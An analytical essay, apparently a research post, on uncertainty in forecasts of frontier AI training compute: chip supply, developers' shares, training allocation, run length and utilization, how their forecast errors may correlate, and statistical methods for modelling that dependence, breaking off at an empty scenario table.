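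The fall in OpenAI's share in 2024 may not be real. The 2023 stock of 1.6 million H100e is the sum of the 2022 and 2023 sales in Epoch AI's database, which leaves out older chips. Adding about 300,000 H100e of older chips to each year's total would remove the fall. Dean put the stock at 4 million in 2023 and 8.5 million in 2024, which would mean OpenAI's share rose from 2.6% to 4.5%. OpenAI's figure for 2023 is also rough, since 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding. So we can be fairly confident that OpenAI's share rose in 2025, but not that it rose in 2024.

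Chip supply has grown more slowly since 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the company's accounts.

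If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will gradually fall toward the same rate. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. At that growth rate, they would sell 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar figure in November 2026, a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity in a year.

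The two leading labs are still growing faster than that. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. If each has exactly 5, and the added power runs chips as efficient as the GB200, each lab will have about 5.5 million H100e. If the world's working stock also grows 2.6-fold, from 16 million at the end of 2025 to about 42 million, the two labs' combined share will rise from 18% to about 26% over the same year.

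On this estimate, the labs took 31% of the capacity that came online during 2026, close to Patel's own figure of about 30%. His numbers are therefore consistent with Epoch AI's, though both calculations depend on the labs reaching 5 gigawatts.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

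### How a boom could concentrate chips

Patel's explanation is that the leading labs can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of computing costs $10–15 million a year, and he says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. When demand for its models rises, a lab can pay more for each chip, and companies that earn less from the same chip stop bidding.

Anthropic's recent history fits this account. In December 2025, it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, after a surge in demand for its coding and office products, it had signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts, potentially worth $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, published on a Chinese financial news site. In October, *Anthropic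 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a still higher figure from the company's stock-market filing.

The sums cover different periods, so their ratio doesn't measure the size of the change. The deals may also fall through. For example, either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Even so, this comparison is better evidence than the growth rates, because it compares a plan with what the company did after demand exceeded the plan.

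World supply did not jump in the same way. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about threefold that year, as it had in 2025, and the growth rate in November was slightly lower. Unexpected demand instead raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30%. The labs themselves ran short of capacity, and Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that they were looking for 20–30 megawatt sites because their gigawatt-scale projects were behind schedule. Patel does not expect chip-making equipment suppliers to expand much faster for about three years, despite enormous potential returns.

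Over a year or two, a surprise in demand seems mainly to change who gets the chips. In the common-driver model, demand therefore has a loading close to zero on supply, so the correlation between supply and developer share is also close to zero. A positive correlation is easier to defend in a forecast for 2030.

Surprises that start on the supply side can move chip supply and developer share in opposite directions. If a packaging plant fails, fewer chips reach the market and prices rise, so the labs that can pay the most end up with a larger share of a smaller total. Contracts have a similar effect. If a lab has reserved a fixed number of chips and world supply turns out 20% higher than expected, the lab's share will be 17% smaller than expected. Late data centers are an exception, because when a gigawatt site built for a lab is delayed, both the world's working stock of chips and that lab's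 share of it are lower than forecast.

### How a boom could spread them

Buyers other than labs also acquire chips in a boom. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the working stock. Epoch AI does not break down the rest in full, but it likely includes compute used by smaller developers of language models, by companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and for image, biology and robotics systems.

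Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use many chips. Outside analysts thought that Meta split its computing about equally between these systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. If a boom makes both uses more profitable, Meta's laboratory may get more chips without getting a larger share of the world's supply.

Patel points out that serving open-weight models is already profitable at current prices, so the leading developers have to outbid many other companies for chips. They can do this only while their own models earn much more than open-weight ones. He argues that they would lose some of that advantage if regulation or safety concerns stopped them from releasing their best models. General demand for AI could then exceed forecasts while the leaders' share fell short.

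New entrants sometimes reduce the leaders' share only briefly. Kumar and Manning named xAI among the newcomers that led them to expect more developers at the frontier. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. xAI had built the data center as a competitor, but its chips now add to Anthropic's share.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent many of their chips to others, so the ownership figures don't show which developers used the chips.

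### The largest model share

The evidence against concentration that looks strongest is the fall in the largest model share, which is the fraction of a year's training compute used by the biggest model. Kumar and Manning calculated this share from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

| Year | Largest model | Largest model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
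| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | about 10% |

The 2023 value is Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP divided by the year's total of 1.35e26. Kumar and Manning plot the values for 2017, 2019 and 2021 but don't state them. They treat 2018 as an outlier and describe the other historical values as spread fairly evenly between 10% and 50%.

The share has no clear trend. It fell from 46% to 10%, but more than doubled between 2022 and 2023. If we fit a line to the logarithms of the four values since 2020, the share falls by about 25% a year, with a 95% interval from a 70% fall to a 90% rise. The 2024 value is also uncertain, because Kumar and Manning considered the database incomplete for that year.

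The leading developer's share of chips could be steady or rising even if the largest model share really declined. Developer share is the fraction of all chips in use worldwide that a company uses for any purpose, including experiments and serving users, whereas the largest model share compares one training run with other training runs. A company that doubles its fleet and uses the new chips to serve customers raises its developer share without changing the largest model share.

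In 2024 OpenAI's compute nearly quadrupled, but GPT-4o, the year's largest model in the database, used 3.8e25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra had used in 2023. The largest model share fell by almost three-quarters that year, while OpenAI's share of the world's chips probably changed much less. The largest model share is therefore a poor substitute for a developer's share of chips when estimating a correlation with supply.

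### Trends and surprises

Steady growth alone can produce a very high correlation between chip supply and a developer's share. Suppose supply grows 2.5-fold a year and the share grows 1.4-fold, and each deviates from its trend by about 20% a year for unrelated reasons. Over six years, the correlation between their logarithms will be about 0.94. But the interval depends on the correlation between the deviations, which is zero in this example.

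The record is far too short to test whether chip supply and developer share deviate from their trends together. The OpenAI table contains only two annual changes, and with two points the correlation is always 1 or −1. Here it is −1 because supply grew faster in 2024 and the share grew faster in 2025, but a little more data on old chips could shrink the difference between the years considerably.

Six annual values, which is often all that Kumar and Manning had for setting their model's inputs, are not much better. Suppose an analyst has six pairs of deviations and finds a correlation r of 0.5. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to transform r into a quantity z that is roughly normally distributed:

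z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.55

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. For n = 6 that is 0.58, so the 95% interval for z is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or −0.58 to 1.68. Transforming back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.52 to 0.93.

If the analyst also had to estimate the trends from the same six years, the interval would widen to about −0.68 to 0.96. Even if the trends were already known, the observed correlation would have to exceed 0.81 for the analyst to rule out zero. In the 2030 example, correlations of −0.52 and 0.93 between supply and share give interval ratios of 20 and 97. The data would hardly narrow the range that an analyst might have guessed without them.

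### What Dean's forecast got wrong

Errors in past forecasts are more direct evidence, because they show what forecasters failed to expect. Dean's April 2025 forecast is useful because it covered both factors. It predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold gain in production. It also predicted that the leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold.

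Dean expected AI developers' revenues, in the tens of billions of dollars, both to drive the growth of the stock and to pay for the leaders' larger share. If so, errors in the two forecasts should be positively correlated. Suppose revenue is lower than expected, and the stock actually grows 2-fold a year and the share 1.3-fold. After three years, the stock forecast is 1.4 times too high and the share forecast 1.5 times too high, so the forecast of the leader's compute is 2.2 times too high.

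The forecast has not failed in that way so far. Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, with the leading developer holding 9% of it, or 1.62 million. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 8% higher than that. How much of the error comes from the stock and how much from the share depends on the deployment lag.

| Chips counted in the world stock | Stock against forecast | OpenAI's share against forecast | OpenAI's chips against forecast |
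|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold, 20 million | +11% | −3% | +8% |
| One-quarter lag, 16 million | −11% | +21% | +8% |
| Two-quarter lag, 12 million | −33% | +61% | +8% |

The stock and share errors have opposite signs in every row, largely because the share is calculated by dividing by the stock. This cancellation therefore isn't evidence about how the industry behaves.

Comparing growth from a common starting date is fairer. Dean's forecast started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, with OpenAI holding 5.4%, and implied that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's share 1.7-fold. By Epoch AI's count of chips sold, the stock grew 3-fold and the share 1.5-fold. Supply growth was therefore about 40% higher than forecast, and share growth about 9% lower. This is slight evidence against the idea that a boom raises both, but it covers only one year, and errors in the 2024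 estimates could explain much of the difference.

The same forecast was much too high for xAI. Dean expected the company to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 to the roughly 200,000 it already had, but Epoch AI estimates that it finished the year with 615,000 in total. Supply grew faster than expected that year, but xAI's share was less than half of what Dean had forecast.

Developers' shares of the chip supply add up to 100%, so if one developer's share tends to rise with supply, the combined share of the others must tend to fall. An analyst who assumes a positive correlation therefore needs a reason to expect the particular developer in the forecast to gain share when supply is high. The case for a positive correlation is stronger when the forecast is about whichever company turns out to be leading, because companies that gain share in a supply boom are more likely to lead afterward.

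### The ceiling on share

Faster growth than the world's can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs with 20% of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share of the world total doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 84% after five. It would pass 100% in the sixth year, which is impossible. If the world total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, and the labs' total still quadruples each year, their share reaches 80% in a little over three years.

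Patel thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could take as much as 40–50% of the new compute in 2027. Company plans suggest a slower pace. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, put Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. OpenAI's plan for 2027, the "low double-digit" gigawatts, might mean 12. Together the two would then add about 11 gigawatts in 2027, or 22% of the 50 that Patel assumes for the world. Part of the gap arises because Patel counts the chips that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models, but adding 25% for such chips raises the figure only to 28%. The labs may well sign more deals, but the gap between these forecasts for next year shows how uncertain developer share still is.

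Prices may limit the share well before it reaches 100%. Patel doubts the two labs could buy 70–80% of new compute in 2028 at near current prices. He thinks they might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, two to four times as much as now, and that Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell.

As the labs' share of chip supply approaches a limit, it has less room to exceed its forecast. In log-odds, which keep a share between 0 and 1, an upward surprise of 0.5 raises a 20% share to 29%, a relative increase of nearly half, but raises an 80% share only to 87%, a relative increase of 9%. Once the share is near its limit, extra demand can raise the labs' compute only by raising world supply.

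A correlation estimated while the labs held 20% would apply poorly to a period when they hold 80%. In the 2030 example, where the share ranged from 10% to 40%, a correlation of 0.5 between share and supply raised the interval ratio from 38 to 64. If the share ranged from 67% to 95%, the same correlation would raise the ratio only from 29 to 34. The labs' chip count would also follow the world total closely, so errors in the two would have a correlation near 1.

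Nearly all of the uncertainty about the labs' chips would then come from world supply. For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling each year, world supply would have to quadruple too. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to triple annually, from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending instead grew 70% a year, as it has recently at the largest cloud companies, the amount of computing power added annually would grow about 2.2-fold each year.

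## How training allocation, run length and utilization respond to a boom

A developer that gets more chips in a boom still has to decide how many to use for its largest run and for how long, and the new chips may work more or less efficiently than the old ones. Demand can affect these choices quickly, but it raises world chip supply much more slowly, so over a year or two it can't create much correlation between supply and the other factors. Correlations with supply matter mainly in forecasts several years ahead.

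### Chips for research and chips for users

Training allocation is the share of a developer's chips that do R&D multiplied by the share of those R&D chips that work on the final run. When a developer gains users, it moves chips out of R&D to answer their requests. Competition pushes it to move chips back, because a developer whose models fall behind will lose its users.

The pressure to use chips for serving users looks strong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If a developer's capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, meeting all the demand would require it to nearly triple the fraction of its chips that serve users every year. No developer can do that for long, so prices must rise or some users must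 go without.

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 computing spending on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research computing over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and $5 billion of total R&D computing. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion, and R&D's share of computing spending would be 80% instead of 74%. The press reports relied on documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

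Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI took a figure of $4.1 billion for R&D computing from press reports and inferred from the company's gross margin that serving users cost $2.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's computing bill went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

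| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion (remainder) | about 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 50% |

The share of computing that served users rose at OpenAI, from 26% to about 45%, and fell at Anthropic, from 40% to less than 33%. Anthropic is better evidence about a boom, because demand for its models far exceeded its plans. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs were 3.8 times as high, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its spending on serving fell from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue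 in 2025 to less than 19 cents in early 2026. Some of that drop could be due to accounting, since the 2025 figure treats every cost of revenue as computing. But its size suggests that Anthropic met the surge mostly by earning more from each chip, without taking chips from research.

Anthropic may have done so deliberately. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with finance chief Krishna Rao, the company will keep a minimum amount of compute for model development even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

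A minimum like this creates a negative correlation between the number of chips a developer has and the share it uses for R&D. Suppose a developer expects 1 million chips and reserves 500,000 for R&D. If only 800,000 arrive, it still uses 500,000 for R&D, so the R&D share rises from 50% to 62.5%.

### From research to the final run

Demand has a less obvious effect on the second fraction, the share of R&D spending that goes to the final run. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending went to other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the cost of each released model's final run. For GPT-4.5, it combined its ranges for chip count and run length with a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million, most of the estimated total of roughly $0.5 billion for all final runs.

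The same ranges give a rough value for the training allocation. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily between its estimated sizes at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024. A run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would then have used 20–50% of the fleet, with a midpoint of 32%.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, took a smaller fraction of the company's chips than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, also used less training compute. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily, it reached about 640,000 H100e by the end of April 2025, and a run with as many chips as GPT-4.5's would have needed 10% of it. GPT-5 may have needed more chips than its training compute implies if utilization was low, but it is plausible that the fraction allocated to the run fell threefold from GPT-4.5's.

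This case doesn't show that the forecast errors are correlated, or that allocation falls when a developer gets more chips, because OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was within 8% of Dean's forecast. However, OpenAI used its chips differently than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the leading company would finish a run of 1e27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4, by May 2025. Until GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before.

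Comparing companies of different sizes also gives little sign of a strong relationship. OpenAI's R&D computing budget was 35 times MiniMax's, yet MiniMax spent only 2.4 times as large a fraction on final runs (22.6% against 9.6%). Most of that difference comes from MiniMax's Hailuo video models. Without them, Epoch AI estimates MiniMax's fraction at 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This estimate is low because it removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Still, if the fraction hardly changes between companies whose budgets differ 35-fold, an unexpected 30% change in one company's fleet probably wouldn't change it much either.

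Forecasters disagree about allocation far more than this evidence would suggest. In its 2024 forecast for 2030, Epoch AI allocated 80% of a company's chips to training. Dean estimates that all training runs together use 40% of the leading company's computing through 2026, falling to 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of all AI computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They follow Dean's analysis for this split, so the two forecasts are not independent support for 40%.

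In Dean's forecast, the training allocation falls even though the share of compute used to serve external users also falls, from 30% in 2025 to 13% in late 2027. Research experiments rise from 5% to 35% because AI systems do much of the research and need chips to test their ideas. In that scenario, a race between developers reduces the training allocation, contrary to the simple argument that competition raises it. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

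### Why faster growth shortens runs

A longer run has to start earlier, when the developer has fewer chips. Suppose the developer must finish by a fixed date, when it will have K chips, and that its fleet grows at a continuous rate g. It then had K × exp(−gT) chips T years before the finish. If the run uses a fixed fraction of the chips available at the start and adds none later, its total computation is proportional to

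K × T × exp(−gT)

The derivative with respect to T is K × exp(−gT) × (1 − gT). It is positive when T is below 1/g and negative when T is above it, so the computation is largest at T = 1/g. When the fleet triples every year, g is ln 3, or 1.10, and the best run length is 0.91 years, about 11 months. When it quadruples, g is 1.39 and the best run length is a little under 9 months.

Faster growth therefore raises the number of chips and shortens the best training run, so errors in forecasting the two partly cancel. If a two-year forecast assumes that the fleet triples each year and it instead quadruples, the fleet ends up 1.78 times as large as forecast. The best run is 21% shorter, so its computation is only 1.41 times the forecast. The cancellation helps much less over five years, because the same mistake makes the fleet 4.2 times as large as forecast while the run is still only 21% shorter.

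A training run half as long as the best length, 1/g, still achieves 82% of the maximum compute, because it starts later and has more chips. A developer in a hurry to release a product could easily accept that loss, so 1/g is better treated as an upper limit on run length than as a prediction.

The derivation also depends on the number of chips being fixed when the run starts. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The run's total compute is then proportional to K × (1 − exp(−gT))/g, which keeps rising as T increases, so growth in chips alone no longer limits how long a run should last.

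What still sets one is that a run is committed early to a design that later research will improve on. If algorithms improve at a rate h and the developer fixes its method at the start, the best length becomes

T = ln(1 + g/h)/g

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so h is 1.10. The best run length would again be 11 months with a constant fleet, 7.6 months if the fleet tripled every year, and 7.1 months if it quadrupled. Going from tripling to quadrupling still shortens the run, but by 7% instead of 21%.

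Epoch AI's limit on training run length leaves out growth in the chip fleet. It combines 3-fold yearly algorithmic progress with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar, for total growth of 4.05-fold a year. The resulting limit is 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

### What developers have done

Training runs have become longer as chip supply has grown, although the derivation might seem to predict shorter ones. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest by compute when released. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

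The two findings are compatible because most of those runs were well below the limit. GPT-4.5 is typical. The trend implies a run of about four months for a model released in early 2025, which is also the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's run. Developers could lengthen their runs as they became better at keeping large clusters working, regardless of chip supply.

On the current trend, run length reaches the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extending the trend to the end of 2029 would give runs of about 20 months, 2.4 times the limit. That would bias the central estimate, and adding a correlation between factors would not correct it. Once runs reach the limit, an unexpected change in the pace of progress should affect their length more directly, so the negative correlation is easier to defend for 2030 than for 2025.

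The derivation supports the negative correlation between run length and chip efficiency in Epoch AI's 2024 model, but not the positive correlation between run length and chip production.

Competition also shortens runs. In late 2024 OpenAI could improve its models most efficiently by expanding post-training, using new methods for training models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. They appeared around September 2024, when GPT-4.5's run was probably ending. Epoch AI argues that applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. OpenAI instead released a smaller model sooner.

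This is one company's decision, and Epoch AI inferred the reasons from outside. But it fits the derivation, since the long training run committed OpenAI to a method that was soon out of date. A boom that brings in more research money and more rivals would make methods go out of date unexpectedly more often.

### Utilization

There is very little direct evidence of how a boom would affect utilization. EngGPT2 averaged 21% utilization on at most 512 chips, which was below the usual range for much larger runs. If efficiency depended only on size and fell as runs grew, EngGPT2 should have had higher utilization than those runs. Large developers have more engineers to tune their systems, so comparisons between companies can hide any efficiency lost to size.

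Utilization will probably fall when a single developer expands its cluster. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average, and each failure stops the whole run for five minutes. A run on 512 chips would be interrupted about every 86 hours and lose almost no time. With 100,000 chips, a failure would occur after about every 26 minutes of work, and the run would be stopped about 16% of the time. Spare chips and faster restarts can recover much of this time, so the loss depends on engineering as well as cluster size.

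New chips could lower utilization if their peak speed rises faster than the speed of their memory and connections. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. Epoch AI therefore assumed 15–35% utilization for pre-training on the H800, lower than its usual figure. This range is an assumption and does not come from a measured comparison of the two chips.

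Spreading a run over several sites should also reduce utilization, because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances. The developer may instead keep the run at one site, which reduces the share of its chips allocated to the run. Dean doubted that OpenAI's data centers were well enough connected in 2024 to support a run on more than about 100,000 H100s. In 2026 the leading labs were looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts. A 30-megawatt site with GB200s holds about 36,000 H100e, so the run in the worked estimate would need ten such sites. The labs could more easily use these sites to serve customers and save their largest ones for training.

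The growth of post-training may have the largest effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, and producing answers uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI's analysis of final runs puts utilization during reinforcement learning at 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix.

Dean expects post-training to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. If we treat all post-training as reinforcement learning and use the midpoint utilization rates of 23% for pre-training and 10% for post-training, average utilization falls from 18% to 11%. With the lower range for reinforcement learning, it falls by almost three-quarters. Dean's compute budget omits this decline because it assumes 30% utilization in every period. If demand for coding agents pushes developers toward more post-training, a boom would lower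 utilization.

Correlation with chip supply matters less for utilization than for the other factors, as long as the utilization range is narrow. The upper end of the range for chip supply in 2030 was 20 times the lower end. Combining that range with 30–50% utilization, treated as an 80% interval, gives a ratio of 21 between the upper and lower ends if the errors are independent and 18 if their correlation is −0.3.

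Errors in utilization may be correlated across models. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs, it drew one utilization rate in each simulation and applied it to every model, reasoning that utilization depends largely on conditions across the market or period. An error in a shared rate doesn't average out when an analyst adds up several runs.

### The sign of each correlation

Allocation, run length and utilization are also related to each other, because developers usually fix the amount of computation before a run begins by choosing the size of the model and the amount of training data. If a developer plans for 100 days at 40% utilization but achieves only 30%, it can finish the same training in 133 days. It can also run for longer if it gets fewer chips than planned.

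This implies negative correlations between run length and both other factors. In the earlier example of a hypothetical OpenAI run, setting these two correlations to −0.3 would reduce the interval ratio from 7.5 to 5.5. But a developer that has to meet a release date may stop training early, as OpenAI's choices for GPT-5 suggest, and then the errors don't cancel. How much they cancel depends on whether developers stick to the planned amount of training or to the deadline, and there is too little public evidence to tell which is more common.

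The table gives the likely sign of the correlation between errors in each pair of factors. "Developer's chips" means world chip supply times the developer's share, so those rows apply to surprises in either one. For surprises in world supply, the signs apply mainly to forecasts several years ahead.

| Pair | Likely sign | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and share | Near zero for a year or two, possibly positive by 2030 | Demand raises the leaders' share faster than it raises supply | Mostly argument; the data show trends and one year of forecast errors |
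| Developer's chips and allocation | Weakly negative | Labs protect a minimum for R&D and plan runs of a given size | Argument, with weak data from a few companies |
| Developer's chips and run length | Negative | Faster growth makes it costlier to start early | Argument; the observed lengthening is a trend and doesn't test it |
| Developer's chips and utilization | Weakly negative | Larger clusters, newer chips and more sites are harder to use fully | Argument |
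| Allocation and run length | Negative if the amount of training is fixed | Fewer chips need more time | Argument |
| Allocation and utilization | Weakly negative | Additional chips may be at other sites | Argument |
| Run length and utilization | Negative if the amount of training is fixed | Less efficient chips need more time | Argument |

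## Modelling dependence when the correlations are unknown

Analysts can argue for the likely signs of many correlations in the chain, but nobody knows their sizes. An analyst who doesn't want to assume independence can guess the correlations, use a few scenarios instead of a probability distribution, or calculate bounds that hold whatever the correlations are.

### Judged correlations

An analyst might guess a correlation by judging how strongly a common driver such as demand affects each factor. The simulation then has to reproduce that correlation without changing the range of any single factor. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas, 1999) reports that most software did this with a method Iman and Conover published in 1982. The method uses rank correlation, which compares the positions of values in sorted lists instead of the values themselves.

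1. Draw a list of values for each factor from its own distribution, with no link between the lists.
2. Draw a second set of lists from normal distributions that have the chosen correlation, and keep only the rank of each number.
3. Reorder the first lists so that their ranks match those of the second set.
4. Multiply across each row.

Here is the method with five draws of the world's working chips and a developer's share of them.

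| Chips (millions) | Share as drawn | Product (millions) | Share after reordering | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 1.10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 14 | 15% | 2.10 | 9% | 1.26 |
| 16 | 11% | 1.76 | 13% | 2.08 |
| 18 | 9% | 1.62 | 11% | 1.98 |
| 22 | 13% | 2.86 | 15% | 3.30 |

The reordering raises the rank correlation from 0 to 0.8 and the largest product from 2.86 million to 3.30 million. The five shares are the same, so the analyst's range for the share does not change.

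A copula does the same thing with a formula. It gives the probability that two quantities are both below chosen percentiles of their own distributions. For example, the chance that both are below their medians is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. With a normal copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 makes that chance 33%.

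Ferson and colleagues describe how to simulate a normal copula. Suppose an analyst thinks that a developer's number of chips and its training allocation have a rank correlation of −0.3, and that any allocation from 10% to 40% is equally likely.

1. Convert the rank correlation ρ to an ordinary one with the formula r = 2 sin(πρ/6). This gives −0.313.
2. Draw two normal random numbers with that correlation. If the number for chips is 1 and the allocation's own number is 0.5, the allocation's new number is −0.313 × 1 + 0.950 × 0.5, or 0.16.
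3. Convert each number to a percentile and look up that percentile in the factor's own distribution. The number 0.16 is at the 56th percentile, which is an allocation of 27%.

Without the correlation, the allocation in this draw would have been 31%.

Guessed correlations can contradict each other. If chip supply has a correlation of 0.8 with share and −0.8 with run length, then share and run length must have a correlation of −0.28 or lower. An analyst who leaves that last correlation at zero has chosen three values that can't all be true. Negative guesses need particular care, because six factors can't all have correlations below −0.2 with one another. If every correlation is −0.3, the formula for equally uncertain factors gives their product a negative variance. Ferson and colleagues warn that some simulation software does not check whether the correlations entered are possible together.

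In its September 2026 model of developers' computing, Epoch AI uses a guessed correlation of 0.5 for two pairs of quantities. The first pair is Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and in 2025. The second is Google DeepMind's share of the chips in Google's cloud business (20–60%) and its share of Google's remaining AI chips (40–80%). These two shares are plausibly correlated because heavy use of DeepMind's Gemini models would raise both.

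Neither guess has much effect. If the two parts of DeepMind's share were independent, the interval for the whole share would be about 34–63% instead of 32–67%, and the interval ratio for DeepMind's chips would fall from 2.5 to 2.3. The ratio for Anthropic's rate of spending at the end of 2024 would fall from 1.64 to about 1.58.

Elsewhere Epoch AI assumes independence, even for Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs, where it accepts that one could argue for a positive or a negative correlation. It also treats Meta's Nvidia and AMD chips as independent, which it calls a simplifying assumption. The ratio for Meta's total is about 1.5, and it would stay between 1.4 and 1.6 for any correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. These simplifications are reasonable because each correlation links two parts of a sum, and both parts have fairly narrow ranges.

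### The same correlation, different tails

Even a correct correlation does not fully describe how two factors are related. Haas showed that the choice of copula or algorithm can substantially change the results of a risk assessment.

Suppose two factors each have a 90% interval from half to twice the median, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5. One way to model this is with a normal copula. Another is to assume a 50% chance that the factors move together perfectly and a 50% chance that they are independent, which also gives a correlation of 0.5. In both models, the 95th percentile of the product is 3.3 times the median. But the 99.9th percentile is 9.5 times the median with the normal copula and 11.3 times with the mixture. The choice of model therefore hardly affects the 90% interval here, but it does matter for estimates of one-in-a-thousand outcomes.

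Uncertainty about the inputs can have a larger effect than the choice of copula. Ades and Lu (2002), in *Correlations between parameters in risk models*, reanalyzed Haas's example of two dioxins emitted by seven waste incinerators. Haas's methods had put the 97.5th percentile of the combined toxicity between 263 and 288. Ades and Lu got 377 by simulating two correlated lognormal quantities with the correlation and spreads observed in the data.

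They then treated the means, the spreads and the correlation as uncertain, since seven incinerators are too few to estimate them precisely. The observed correlation was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.97. Allowing for this uncertainty raised the 97.5th percentile to 865, while the median stayed at about 13.

Ades and Lu's method needs original data on both quantities, which analysts of AI chips rarely have. An analyst can still imitate part of it by drawing the correlation from a range in each simulation instead of fixing it at 0.5. However, the correlations are still judged, and the output looks as precise as it would if someone had measured them.

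### Scenarios

A scenario fixes several inputs at once, so the analyst has to decide which values go together but doesn't have to quantify their correlation. Epoch AI took this approach in its May 2025 forecast of how many notable AI models would exceed various compute thresholds, varying three inputs between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
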